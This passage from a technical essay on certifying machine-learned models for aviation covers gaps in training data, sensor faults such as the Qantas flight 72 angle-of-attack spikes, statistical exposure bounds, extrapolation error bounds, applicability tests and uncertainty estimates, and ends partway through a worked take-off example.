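Stefani and colleagues stress that a sample in a bin shows only that somebody tested the region. They borrow an account from conventional software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first condition.

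A correct answer at one sampled point leaves most of the bin unchecked. Each bin in the study spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second. If the model switches from one advisory to another within a bin, a correct answer on one side of the switch doesn't show whether the model is correct on the other.

Coverage is also defined over the parameters that engineers list, whereas a neural network converts its inputs into its own features. Stefani and colleagues point out that very different inputs can be close together in this feature space, and similar inputs can be far apart. A dataset that fills every bin may therefore leave parts of the feature space empty. Stefani and colleagues regard the two kinds of coverage as complementary, and their method measures only coverage of the listed parameters.

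Measures of the second kind are less mature. EASA's contractors tested one on a network that detects lightning damage. The measure, *neuron coverage*, counts the parts of a network whose response exceeds a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, almost all the units they examined in the middle of the network were active, while at 0.55 the first half of the network was mostly inactive. They concluded that no single threshold was adequate. They also thought the patterns hinted that the data were fairly representative, but the test set they used for this contained only three pictures.

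## How inputs can reach an unsampled region in service

Equipment faults can give a model inputs from a physically impossible region, although engineers usually justify leaving such a region empty by arguing that no input will ever fall there. No airfield at 10,000 feet reaches 50 °C, for example, but the take-off model's temperature and altitude readings pass through a thermometer, an altimeter, wiring and software. A fault in any of these can produce an impossible combination of readings.

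How often that happens matters because a trained model does not fail at random. Once it has stopped learning, the same input always produces the same output, right or wrong. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, therefore defines a model's probability of failure as

Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) Pr(x)

where 1_f(x) is 1 if the model f gives a wrong output for the input x and 0 if it gives a right one, Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs in service, and the sum runs over all inputs. Wrong outputs in an impossible region add nothing to the sum as long as Pr(x) is zero there, but x is the signal that reaches the model. Pai's worked example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. It assumes that the camera works, is calibrated and transmits the scene faithfully, which keeps the example simple but leaves sensor faults out of the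 probabilities.

### How faults produce impossible combinations

Suppose a model takes static pressure and altitude from satellite navigation as inputs, and the pressure sensor sticks at 1,013 hPa on a runway at sea level. The aircraft then climbs at 2,000 feet per minute. After about 830 feet, or 25 seconds, the pair leaves the 30 hPa band that allows for weather. By 20,000 feet, the reported pressure is more than twice the actual pressure. If the altitude came from the same pressure sensor, both inputs would freeze together. The model would receive an ordinary pair for an aircraft on the ground, and no check on the combination would reveal the fault.

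A unit error can move an input into or out of a void region. On a 10 °C day at the 8,000-foot airport, a thermometer that reports in Fahrenheit sends 50. If the software reads this as Celsius, the model receives 50 °C at 8,000 feet, equivalent to about 66 °C at sea level. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. On a 30 °C day, software that reads a Celsius value of 30 as Fahrenheit converts it to −1 °C, which falls among the winter take-offs that the airline recorded. By the density rule, the aircraft needs 3,010 metres, but a perfect model given −1 °C would predict only about 2,420. Kaakai and colleagues note that such "inliers" are hard to detect in operation because they look like correct data.

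Two working sensors can also produce an impossible pair of readings if one arrives late. An aircraft on a 3-degree approach at 70 metres per second loses about 12 feet of height every second. If a landing model combines a current camera picture with a height reading that is four seconds old, the height input is about 48 feet too high. One nautical mile out, the picture shows the runway as it looks from 318 feet while the height input is 366 feet, a combination that can't occur at that distance when both readings are taken at the same time.

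An attacker may also feed a sensor false signals, which engineers call *spoofing*. For example, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites could raise the reported altitude while the pressure stays the same. Past flights are not a useful guide to how likely this is, because the attacker chooses the input and may choose it because the model handles it badly. The usual safety analysis leaves such attacks out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes *System Design and Analysis* (2024) to advise manufacturers on how to assess aircraft systems. Its definition of an external event includes gusts, icing and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and similar acts.

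### An angle of attack that the aircraft never had

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, gives the official account. The aircraft had three units that supplied its speed, altitude and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Two minutes before the dive, one of them began to send false values in short spikes. The flight recorder stored angles of attack of 2.1, 50.625 and 2.1 degrees in three successive samples, one second apart. An airliner in level cruise cannot change its angle of attack that fast, and the other two units were working normally.

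The ATSB found that the faulty unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The unit sent each value as a string of bits, and the label determined what the bits meant. The bit that stood for 32,768 feet in an altitude stood for 45 degrees in an angle of attack. An altitude of 37,000 feet would therefore be read as an angle of attack of 50.8 degrees, which the recorder would store as 50.625 because it used coarser steps. Some later spikes in the angle of attack did not match the altitude, but 88 per cent of the spikes in Mach number matched it exactly.

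The flight control computers normally used the average of the first two units' angles of attack. To guard against false values, they compared all three units' values and, if one of the first two deviated, used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next values as valid. Two spikes happened to fall 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers averaged 50.6 and 2.1 degrees to get about 26 and pitched the nose down to prevent a stall. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew.

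Airbus developed the algorithm in 1991 and 1992 as conventional software, without machine learning, so the incident is not evidence of how a learned model would respond to the same spikes. It does show that a false value can reach the flight controls marked as valid. The unit checked that values were within their permitted ranges before the point where the fault occurred, and 50.625 degrees was within the range anyway.

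The unit's manufacturer had analysed how it could fail, as is normal for such equipment, but had not identified repeated spikes as a possible fault. The ATSB never established what triggered them. Engineers who add artificial sensor faults to a model's training data can likewise simulate only the faults they think of.

### Real states that the data lack

Inputs can also reach an unsampled region when the sensors are working correctly. An aircraft may leave a model's operational design domain (ODD) without anyone noticing, because engineers often define the ODD by conditions, such as weather, that the model's inputs do not directly measure. Dario and colleagues point out that limits set for the whole system do not always match limits in the data a model receives.

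Suppose the ODD of a runway detector requires 5 kilometres of visibility, and crews check visibility in an airport report issued every 30 minutes. If fog arrives at a random moment between two reports, it goes unreported for 15 minutes on average. With a landing every two minutes, seven or eight crews would use the detector outside its ODD even though the latest report showed at least 5 kilometres of visibility.

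If the ODD lacks a parameter, a monitor may have nothing to check. An incomplete list of parameters can wrongly place points inside the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues call these points "novelty" data and note that monitoring in service may be unable to detect them. Engineers who knew how to detect them would have put the missing parameter on the list.

An airline can change how often its model receives inputs from an unsampled region by changing its routes or aircraft. In the take-off example, a new route raises the share of warm take-offs from the 8,000-foot airport from zero to one in 1,000. If the airline then replaces a tenth of its fleet with a heavier type, and the model takes weight as an input, one take-off in ten may come from a region without data.

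New procedures can also move inputs into an unsampled region, sometimes across a whole continent. In 2002, authorities across most of Europe halved the minimum vertical separation between airliners at 29,000 to 41,000 feet, from 2,000 feet to 1,000. Older recordings from those altitudes would contain few aircraft passing with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation, but such passes became routine after the change.

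A failure elsewhere in an aircraft can force the aircraft into a state that crews otherwise avoid. After losing cabin pressure, for example, an aircraft can make an emergency descent at nearly twice the 3,200 feet per minute that Stefani and colleagues allowed for in their VerticalCAS study. It also passes through altitudes where other aircraft are cruising. The failure therefore makes an unusual input and a possible conflict more likely at the same time, so an engineer who treated them as independent would underestimate the risk.

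### What a record without an occurrence can show

An airline's records can put an upper limit on exposure. Suppose that none of n flights produced an input in region A. If each flight has a probability p of producing one, and the flights are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

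The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 flights, the bound is 1 in 1,000 per flight. The true probability may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 flights cannot show that.

Aviation authorities set much stricter limits when a failure could destroy the aircraft. European guidance from the time of the A330's certification, reproduced by the ATSB, says that catastrophic failures should be "extremely improbable", meaning less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. For hazardous failures, which may seriously injure or kill a few of the people on board, the limit is 10⁻⁷. The FAA now defines an extremely improbable failure condition as one not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. According to Sassofia (2024), a training firm that restates the European guidance, regulators arrived at 10⁻⁹ by taking a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour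 for all catastrophic failures combined and dividing it equally among an arbitrarily assumed 100 such failures.

The last column below applies the 3/n rule to these limits and to two from Pai's no-entry sign example.

| What the limit applies to | Limit | Experience needed without an occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failure, such as the loss of the no-entry alert | 10⁻³ per flight hour | 3,000 flight hours |
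| Missed signs, as allocated to Pai's learned component | 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight | 15,000 flights |
| Hazardous failure | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 30 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |

By the end of 2009, all A330s and the closely related A340s together had flown about 28 million hours, less than one per cent of the last figure.

These limits apply to failures, and exposure is only one factor in the probability of failure. If an engineer could show that at most one input in 100 from a region leads to a harmful error, she could accept 100 times as much exposure as if every input did. Without data from the region, she usually cannot show this. The cautious assumption is then that every input there causes harm, so the exposure itself has to meet the limit.

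Even a long operating record may not prove that an aircraft meets a safety limit. The ATSB classed the Qantas dive as hazardous and noted that one occurrence in 28 million hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, was within the limit of 10⁻⁷. That rate is the best single estimate, but with one occurrence in n hours, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 4.7/n, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Because the upper bound exceeds the limit, the record is consistent with the aircraft having met the limit but does not prove it.

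### Which flights count as trials

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, so for camera data n is the number of approaches, not the number of video frames. If the sun is never low behind the runway in 100 recorded approaches, the upper bound on the probability of that condition is 3 in 100 per approach. Using the 180,000 frames from those approaches as n would wrongly give 1 in 60,000.

Hours flown with different pieces of equipment may not be equivalent either. Units of the type that failed on the Qantas flight had the same fault three times in 128 million hours of operation. Two of those faults occurred in the same unit within 25 months, during which it could have run for at most about 18,000 hours. The ATSB thought that only a small number of units were susceptible. The average fault rate over all units greatly understated the risk for an aircraft that carried one of them.

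The trials also have to resemble future service. Once an airline opens the route to the 8,000-foot airport, it can't use its earlier records to set an upper limit on how often flights will take off from there.

Someone also has to notice the occurrence. The unit on the Qantas aircraft transmitted the angle of attack 16 times a second, but the recorder stored it once a second, so a single false value had a one in 16 chance of being recorded. If every occurrence were a single false value, 3,000 flights with none recorded would support an upper bound no lower than 1.6 per cent. When the unit first failed, in September 2006, the crew received false stall warnings for half an hour and then switched it off. Mechanics tested the system and found nothing wrong, and the ATSB accepted that there had been good reasons not to investigate further. Until the second failure, anyone searching for known cases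 of this fault would have found none.

### What a physical argument adds

Physics can support a much lower estimate of the chance of meeting an unsampled input than a fleet's records can, because its evidence comes from outside the fleet. If 3,000 flights never met a pressure of 1,013 hPa at 20,000 feet, the records limit the chance to 1 in 1,000 per flight. The law that pressure falls with height explains why that combination cannot occur, and it rests on centuries of measurements, to which another million flights would add almost nothing.

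The law applies to the air, however, and the signal needs a second term:

P(input in A) ≤ P(the world is in A) + P(a fault puts the signal in A)

Physics can make the first term practically zero. The second term depends on the equipment, and the Qantas fault gives a rough estimate of it. That fault occurred three times in 128 million hours, which is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for each unit, or 7 × 10⁻⁸ for an aircraft with three. If a model uses all three units, this fault alone would produce false and possibly impossible inputs about 70 times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows.

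The first term must also include the chance that the argument is wrong. An engineer may have mistaken an equipment limit or her own assumption for a law of nature, or allowed too little for the weather. Suppose the chance of such a mistake is 1 in 10,000, and that inputs would fall in the region once in 10,000 hours if she had made one. Even if her equations give zero, the exposure is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the catastrophic limit.

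Engineers arrive at equipment failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour mostly by multiplying the probabilities of independent failures. If each of two sensors gives a certain false reading once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both give it in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But some causes affect several sensors at once, as when ice blocks multiple airspeed probes. If 1% of each sensor's false readings have a cause that affects both, both give the false reading together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent.

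The FAA advises manufacturers to assume that any single failure will happen, however improbable, and to make sure that it is not catastrophic. If one faulty sensor can send the model an input from the void region, a low exposure figure is therefore not enough. The engineer also has to show that the model's output there, or what the aircraft does with it, cannot cause a catastrophe.

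## How accurate a model is where it has no data

When an input falls in an unsampled region, the chance of harm depends on how wrong the model is there. This error is the middle factor in the formula for inference risk, and it can't be measured directly because the region has no samples. An engineer can sometimes calculate a limit on the error from what she knows about the quantity the model predicts. Otherwise, she can hold out the data from a sampled region, train the model on the rest and test it on the held-out data.

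### How fast an error can grow with distance

Let f be the true function and f̂ the model. A new input x lies at a distance d from the nearest training point x₀. The error at x cannot exceed the sum of three differences:

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f̂(x) − f̂(x₀)| + |f̂(x₀) − f(x₀)| + |f(x₀) − f(x)|

If the model changes by at most K per unit of distance, the first difference is at most Kd. If the true function changes by at most L, the third is at most Ld. Writing e for the model's error at the training point gives

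error at x ≤ e + (L + K)d

K and L are called *Lipschitz constants*.

Suppose the warmest recorded take-off at the 8,000-foot airport was at 20 °C. The model that adds the sea-level effect of heat to the 0 °C figure already predicts a run about 170 metres too short at that temperature. Under the density rule, the actual run grows by at most 20 metres per degree up to 30 °C, and the model's prediction grows by at most 11. The model's error on a 30 °C day is therefore at most 170 + (20 + 11) × 10, or 480 metres. The actual error is about 250 metres. The bound is loose because it allows for the run and the prediction to move in opposite directions, but both rise with temperature.

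Such a bound helps when it is smaller than the margin for error. If the runway is 500 metres longer than the prediction, an error of 480 metres cannot by itself cause an overrun. If the runway is only 300 metres longer, the bound cannot rule out an overrun, even though the actual error is too small to cause one.

Data on both sides of a gap allow a much tighter limit on the model's error if the engineer also knows how sharply the function can bend. On a 0 °C day, the rule gives runs of about 1,810 metres at 4,000 feet and 2,440 at 8,000. A model that draws a straight line between these two points is off by 26 metres at 6,000 feet. The distance bound allows an error of about 690 metres there. If the function's second derivative never exceeds M, the error of a straight line between a and b is at most M(x − a)(b − x)/2, which is 31 metres in this case.

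### Why engineers seldom know L

K is a property of the model, so engineers can calculate a limit on it or enforce one. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) uses *spectral normalisation*, which scales each layer's weights so that the layer stretches distances by at most a chosen factor. K is at most the product of the layers' factors, so if three layers have factors of 2, 3 and 1.5, K is at most 9.

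L is a property of the true function, and the engineer knows it for the take-off run only because the density rule already gives the answer the model is supposed to learn. If she estimates L from the steepest change between recorded take-offs, the estimate can be too low because the function may be steeper inside the gap. It can also be far too high because pilots fly differently. If two take-offs recorded 0.1 °C apart have runs that differ by 30 metres for that reason, they give an estimate of 300 metres per degree.

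Jet engines show how a slope can change just beyond the data. Many are *flat-rated*, meaning they deliver constant thrust up to a certain air temperature and less above it. While thrust is constant, a 1,500-metre take-off run grows by about 5 metres per degree. If thrust falls by 1 per cent per degree above that temperature, the run grows by about 20 metres per degree. An L estimated only from cooler days would be about a quarter of the true one.

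No finite L exists across a sudden jump, such as the drop in lift when a wing stalls. A training point just below the critical angle therefore does not bound the lift just above it, however small d is.

Ataei and colleagues assume L is known, and in their simplest bound they give the model the same constant. If the model also reproduces the nearest recorded value exactly, its error is at most 2Ld plus the largest possible measurement error. They call this bound trivial and derive tighter ones by tracking the error through each layer of the network. With their earlier method, which divided L among the layers by rules of thumb, the actual error exceeded the stated worst case in up to 8.2 per cent of tests. Their new method removed those violations, but its guarantee still depends on the value the engineer supplies for L.

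### A sine curve with a piece missing

In a simple example from 2019, *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* fitted a neural network to a sine curve, with 40 samples for inputs from 0 to 5 and 10 samples for inputs from 10 to 15. The network fitted the curve better in the first interval than in the second, and did very badly on test inputs between 5 and 10, where it had no samples.

The curve is −0.96 at the left edge of the gap and −0.54 at the right edge, but it rises to +1 in between. A straight line across the gap misses this hump by about 1.7. The distance bound at the top of the hump is 2.3, which correctly indicates that the error could be large but not whether the curve rises or falls.

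The same paper describes a classifier that used two distance sensors to detect whether a robot following a wall was turning sharply right. Its accuracy was almost 100 per cent on the training samples and 66 per cent on the test samples, which came largely from other parts of the input space. Its confidence nevertheless remained very high outside its training data.

Common classifiers are built in a way that tends to make them confident far from their training data. *Logistic regression*, for example, turns a score s into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and s grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary between the two classes. If a point with a score of 3 gets a probability of 95 per cent, a point twice as far from the boundary gets 99.8 per cent. The second point may also be much further from any training sample, but a system that rejects only low-confidence predictions would still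 accept the prediction for it.

### Gaps inside and outside the range of the data

*Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution* (Lazebnik, 2024) compares gaps between samples with gaps beyond them. Lazebnik generated datasets with 1 to 50 inputs and 100 to 100,000 samples. For each input, he kept only values from two separate intervals, which left an inside gap between the intervals and an outside gap beyond them. He calculated the correct outputs with a randomly generated formula, added some noise, and used software to search for the best model for each dataset.

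Outside gaps caused larger errors on average. When every input fell in an outside gap, the error reached 9.35 on the paper's scale, compared with 6.11 when every input fell in an inside gap. The scale is doubtful, because the paper divides errors by the average error on ordinary inputs, so a case without gaps should score 1, but its chart shows 0.04. A larger error for outside gaps is still plausible, because an input in an inside gap is at most half the gap's width from the data, while an input in an outside gap can be any distance away.

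More data did not make the model as accurate in the gaps as it was on ordinary inputs. With five input variables, the relative error rose from 4.41 to 8.63 as the number of samples grew from 100 to 100,000, probably because the extra samples improved the model where it already had data and did little for the gaps.

Lazebnik judges each input separately, so the result is less informative about combinations of inputs. For example, a 35 °C day at 7,500 feet counts as inside the range of the data, because the elevation falls between the airline's lower airports and the one at 8,000 feet, and the records include many days at 35 °C. But all the high-altitude take-offs were at 20 °C or below, and a straight line on the plot of elevation against temperature separates this point from every sample. A 30 °C day at 8,000 feet would not even count as a gap, because both values occur in the data. The experiments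 could not reveal this problem because they drew each input independently, which fills all the combinations of the sampled intervals.

Inside gaps can also be riskier if inputs fall in them more often. Lazebnik gives the example of a model of men's heights trained only on data from Bolivia, where the average is 163.0 centimetres, and the Netherlands, where it is 183.8. Most countries' averages fall between these two, so most new inputs would fall in the inside gap.

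### Interpolation with many inputs

Researchers often call a prediction *interpolation* if the input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, and *extrapolation* if it lies outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if the dataset has more than 2^(d/2)/d points and to 0 if it has fewer. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) likewise concludes that the required dataset size grows at least exponentially with the number of dimensions.

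Real pictures behave in much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, to describe each picture by 512 numbers. When they used 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. Since such networks classify new pictures well, they conclude that being outside the hull does little to predict whether a model will be right.

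Real data may vary in only a few independent ways, even when each sample has thousands of numbers. Balestriero and colleagues tested such a case with points along a single winding curve. The number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions of the space the curve wound through. Only data confined to a flat subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space, avoided this growth.

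A circle shows why the hull is a poor guide to where a model is accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that even in two dimensions, every sample can lie outside the hull of the others. Given 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, a new point on the circle is almost certainly outside their hull but within 0.0032 of the nearest one. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, reject the hull as a test of where a model applies because it includes the empty middle of such a circle, as it did the empty middle of the take-off dataset.

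Work in chemistry gives evidence that models can predict well outside the hull. A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is a model, trained on slow quantum-mechanical calculations, that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, examined datasets of ice and water, of six chemical elements, and of small gold clusters. They described each atom's surroundings by a list of numbers and kept the directions in which these varied most. The hull of the training data contained every test point when they kept two directions, but almost none when they kept 10 to 20, apart from points identical to training points. The potentials they trained on the elements and the gold clusters reached their best accuracy only with that larger number of directions.

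The density of nearby training data was a better guide. Zeni and colleagues estimated it at each test point as

ρ = (k − 1)/(MV)

where M is the number of training points and V is the volume that contains the k nearest of them. Average force errors rose as this density fell. The relation differed between materials and models, however, and it held for averages over many points, so a high density does not guarantee that any one prediction is accurate.

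The claims that models cannot extrapolate and that they always do are compatible because they use different definitions of extrapolation. *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* defines it as prediction where there are too few samples, and Balestriero and colleagues define it as prediction outside the hull. The hull is at least useful for the take-off model, which has only two inputs, because it shows which points lie beyond all the data. A camera picture has thousands of pixels, and almost every new picture lies outside the hull, including the ones the model handles well.

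Plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions can hide the fact that a point lies outside the convex hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common plotting methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Each corner lies outside the hull of the rest, but in the plots many appeared to lie among their neighbours.

### Testing where a model applies

A *domain-of-applicability test* accepts or rejects an input according to whether the model is likely to be reliable there. For their test, Schultz and colleagues rescale every input variable to the same spread, use kernel density estimation to calculate the density of the training samples at a new input, and accept the input if the density exceeds a cutoff.

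The method uses the model's errors to choose a density cutoff. It repeatedly withholds data that differ more and more from the rest, trains on what remains and sorts the withheld points into groups by density. A group counts as inside the domain if its typical error is below a chosen limit. The cutoff is the density that best separates these groups from the others. The method uses groups because a single prediction far from the data can be right by luck.

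In trials on four sets of materials data and one artificial set, low density generally went with large errors and misleading estimates of uncertainty. The density test worked for most, but not all, of the combinations of data and model tried. The bell-like curve around each sample falls to exactly zero at a fixed distance, so the density is zero everywhere beyond that distance from all samples. The test can therefore reject an input in a wide void, but it gives the same result whether the input is just past the edge of the data or very far away.

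*Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* proposes a test that produces boundaries a person can read. The test trains a decision tree to separate the real samples from hypothetical points spread evenly over the input space. The tree divides the space into boxes, each defined by a range for every input, such as "above 5,000 feet and above 20 °C". Boxes with few real samples get a low score, and the models the paper tested made larger errors in them on average. The method doesn't have to generate the hypothetical points, because it can calculate how many fall on each side of a cut. If 30 per cent of a box's width is on one side, 30 per cent of the box's hypothetical points are too.

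Both approaches assume that errors in a withheld region resemble errors in a region with no data. The take-off example shows how this can fail. An engineer could withhold the airline's records of warm days at an airport at 4,000 feet and find that the additive model underestimates the take-off run by about 105 metres at 30 °C. At 8,000 feet and the same temperature, the model underestimates it by about 250 metres. In both cases the model extrapolates 30 degrees from the same starting temperature, but heat lengthens the run more at the higher airport.

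### Whether the stated uncertainty grows in a gap

Many models output an uncertainty with each prediction. Part of it reflects random variation in the outcome, which more data cannot remove. The rest, *epistemic* uncertainty, reflects what the model has not learned, so it should grow in a gap in the data. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree.

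Disagreement among the networks cannot reveal an error they all share. If a developer trains 40 take-off models that simply add the effects of heat and elevation, they will all predict about 2,755 metres for the 30 °C day at 8,000 feet. That is some 250 metres too short, but the models' agreement makes the prediction look certain.

Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, compared several methods on a formula for turbulence in a moving fluid. The formula switches between three expressions, so data from one part of its range may not reveal its shape in another, which makes it a good test of accuracy outside the training data. When the training data covered the whole range, a *Gaussian process*, which bases its predictions and uncertainty on similarity to the training samples, had about one-twentieth the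 error of an ensemble of 40 neural networks. Outside the training data, the Gaussian process was still the most accurate method, but its lead over the ensemble was much smaller.

Grogan and colleagues' ranking of the uncertainty estimates depended on the measure they used. In both cases outside the training data, the ensemble scored best on a measure that combines accuracy with stated uncertainty. On calibration alone, meaning how well the stated uncertainty matched the errors, the ensemble and one other neural method did best in only one of the two cases.

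They also show how the type of gap affects the estimate. For a sine curve with samples missing between 4 and 6, the stated uncertainty peaks in the middle of the gap but stays limited, because data on both sides constrain the prediction. Beyond the last samples, the uncertainty soon covers the whole range of the sine curve, which is appropriate for a model that has not learned that the curve repeats.

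The size of the uncertainty in a gap also depends on the method. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compared several methods, which gave similar predictions and uncertainty bands where they had data. Where they had none, the bands reflected each method's assumptions. An engineer who sees a narrow band in a gap therefore cannot tell whether the data justify it. *UP-dROM* (2025), a model that replaces slow simulations of fluid flow, gave more encouraging results. Its uncertainty rose unevenly with distance from the training conditions and was clearly higher where it performed poorly.

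The most extensive check comes from Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outputs from random functions of a known kind, because real data do not include a correct value for the uncertainty. This let them calculate how uncertain a model should be at each input, given the samples it had seen. They ran 17 methods on 312 tasks, half of which had a different pattern of data coverage.

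They compared each method's ranking of inputs by epistemic uncertainty with the correct ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the expected error of its own prediction. As with the 40 take-off models, the difference between that spread and the expected error is the error from the model itself being wrong.

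Wizgall and colleagues also trained the methods on white wines, described by measurements such as acidity, and checked whether the methods gave higher uncertainties for red ones. They scored each method by the chance that a randomly chosen red wine gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen white one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance from the training data alone scored 0.98, and several methods did about as well. The researchers then limited the comparison to reds and whites equally far from the training data. These reds still had unusual combinations of measurements, and a classifier trained on both colours scored 0.95 at telling them from the whites. But the best uncertainty method, an ensemble, scored only 0.67. The two methods that had tracked the correct uncertainty best in the main comparison scored 0.55 and 0.53.

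An uncertainty estimate may pass a test on inputs far from all the data and still fail to flag an unsampled combination of inputs, such as a warm day at a high airport. Such a combination may lie no further from the data than many ordinary inputs. An engineer who relies on the estimate needs to test it on combinations of this kind that were withheld from training.

### When earlier training may have filled the gap

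A large vision model has usually been pretrained on millions of general pictures before a developer trains it for one task, and those pictures may cover conditions missing from the task's dataset. For example, if a runway detector's own dataset contains only clear days, its pretraining data may still have included foggy roads and harbours, which could help the detector find a runway in fog.

Developers often cannot measure how far a test case is from a model's training data, because suppliers rarely disclose all of that data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) describes this problem for models that write software. Test cases may even have been in the pretraining data, which would inflate the score.

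They avoided the problem by training models from scratch on small arithmetic programs. They listed all such programs with up to six operations and arranged them so that programs with similar structures were close together. They trained a model only on programs from the 80 per cent closest to the centre and tested it on programs further out. It performed more than 30 per cent worse on these than on new programs from the central 80 per cent. In a separate experiment, training on a more varied selection raised success on unfamiliar programs from about 10 to 19 per cent. These were small models of arithmetic, so the figures do not carry over to vision.

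The equivalent test for a vision model would remove fog from both the pretraining pictures and the task's dataset. Few developers could afford to repeat the pretraining, but most can leave fog out of the task's dataset and test the finished detector in fog. This measures the combined effect of everything the model has learned. The test pictures should be new, because public ones may have been in the pretraining data. The result applies only to that version of the pretrained model, since the supplier may train the next one on different pictures.

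Some researchers measure the distance between a network's internal responses to pictures instead of between the pictures themselves. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) leaves a pretrained network's weights unchanged and adds an uncertainty that grows as the network's responses move away from those the training data produced. If the developer can compare new pictures only with the task's own, fog may look unfamiliar even when pretraining has prepared the network for it. The detector would then reject pictures the network could have handled.

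The opposite error is more dangerous. Wizgall and colleagues describe *feature collapse*, in which a network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same internal representation as a familiar one. No test based on that representation can detect the difference. Spectral normalisation reduces the problem. It raised uncertainty-ranking scores by 0.10 to 0.11, on the scale from 0 to 1, for four methods that rely on a single network's internal representation.

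Görgen, Heilig and colleagues (2026), in *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning*, are testing distances of this kind on networks that classify satellite and aerial scenes. Their method rejects a picture if the network's internal description of it is too far from those of the training pictures. They report trade-offs between ways of measuring the distance and still describe transferring applicability tests to deep networks as an open research challenge.

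## Deciding what to do about each gap and justifying those that remain

An engineer who has found a gap can fill it, keep the model from answering there, or leave it open. She first works out why the region is empty, because more recording can fill an uncollected region but not an impossible one. She then estimates the three factors of inference risk (exposure, error and severity), chooses one of the three options and records her reasons.

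### Four gaps in the take-off model

The table applies these steps to one gap of each kind. All the figures are illustrative. An ordinary runway overrun has a severity of 1, and an overrun at the diversion airfield has a severity of 5 because the runway there ends at a ravine.

| Gap | Kind | Inputs per million take-offs | Chance of a harmful error | Severity | Harm per million take-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
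| Warm day at the 8,000-foot airport | Uncollected | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 |
| El Alto, above 13,000 feet | Outside the ODD | 1 | 1 in 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Diversion airfield at 6,000 feet | Seldom reached | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 50 °C at 10,000 feet | Physically impossible | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.01 |

Only a faulty thermometer can produce the impossible reading. The figure for El Alto assumes that one take-off in 1,000 is from there, that crews use the manufacturer's printed tables, and that software blocks the model above 10,000 feet. The block fails once in 1,000 attempts to use the model, so the model receives one input from El Alto per million take-offs.

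Suppose the safety assessment sets a limit of 0.5 per million take-offs on the harm from each gap. The harm from the warm days is 20 times that limit, and the other three gaps are within it. Then suppose a software update removes the block and crews start using the model at El Alto. The model receives 1,000 inputs per million take-offs there, and the harm rises to 200, which is 20 times that of the warm days, even though neither the model nor its data has changed. An engineer should therefore recalculate the ranking without each safeguard it relies on, and test those safeguards as thoroughly as the model.

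### Collecting more data

Collecting more data is a good way to fill the gap for warm days at the high airport, because the airline flies then anyway. Crews can keep using the printed tables while the model runs in the background, and the developer can later compare the model's predictions with the recorded take-off runs. An airline with 100,000 take-offs a year would collect about 100 samples a year in these conditions.

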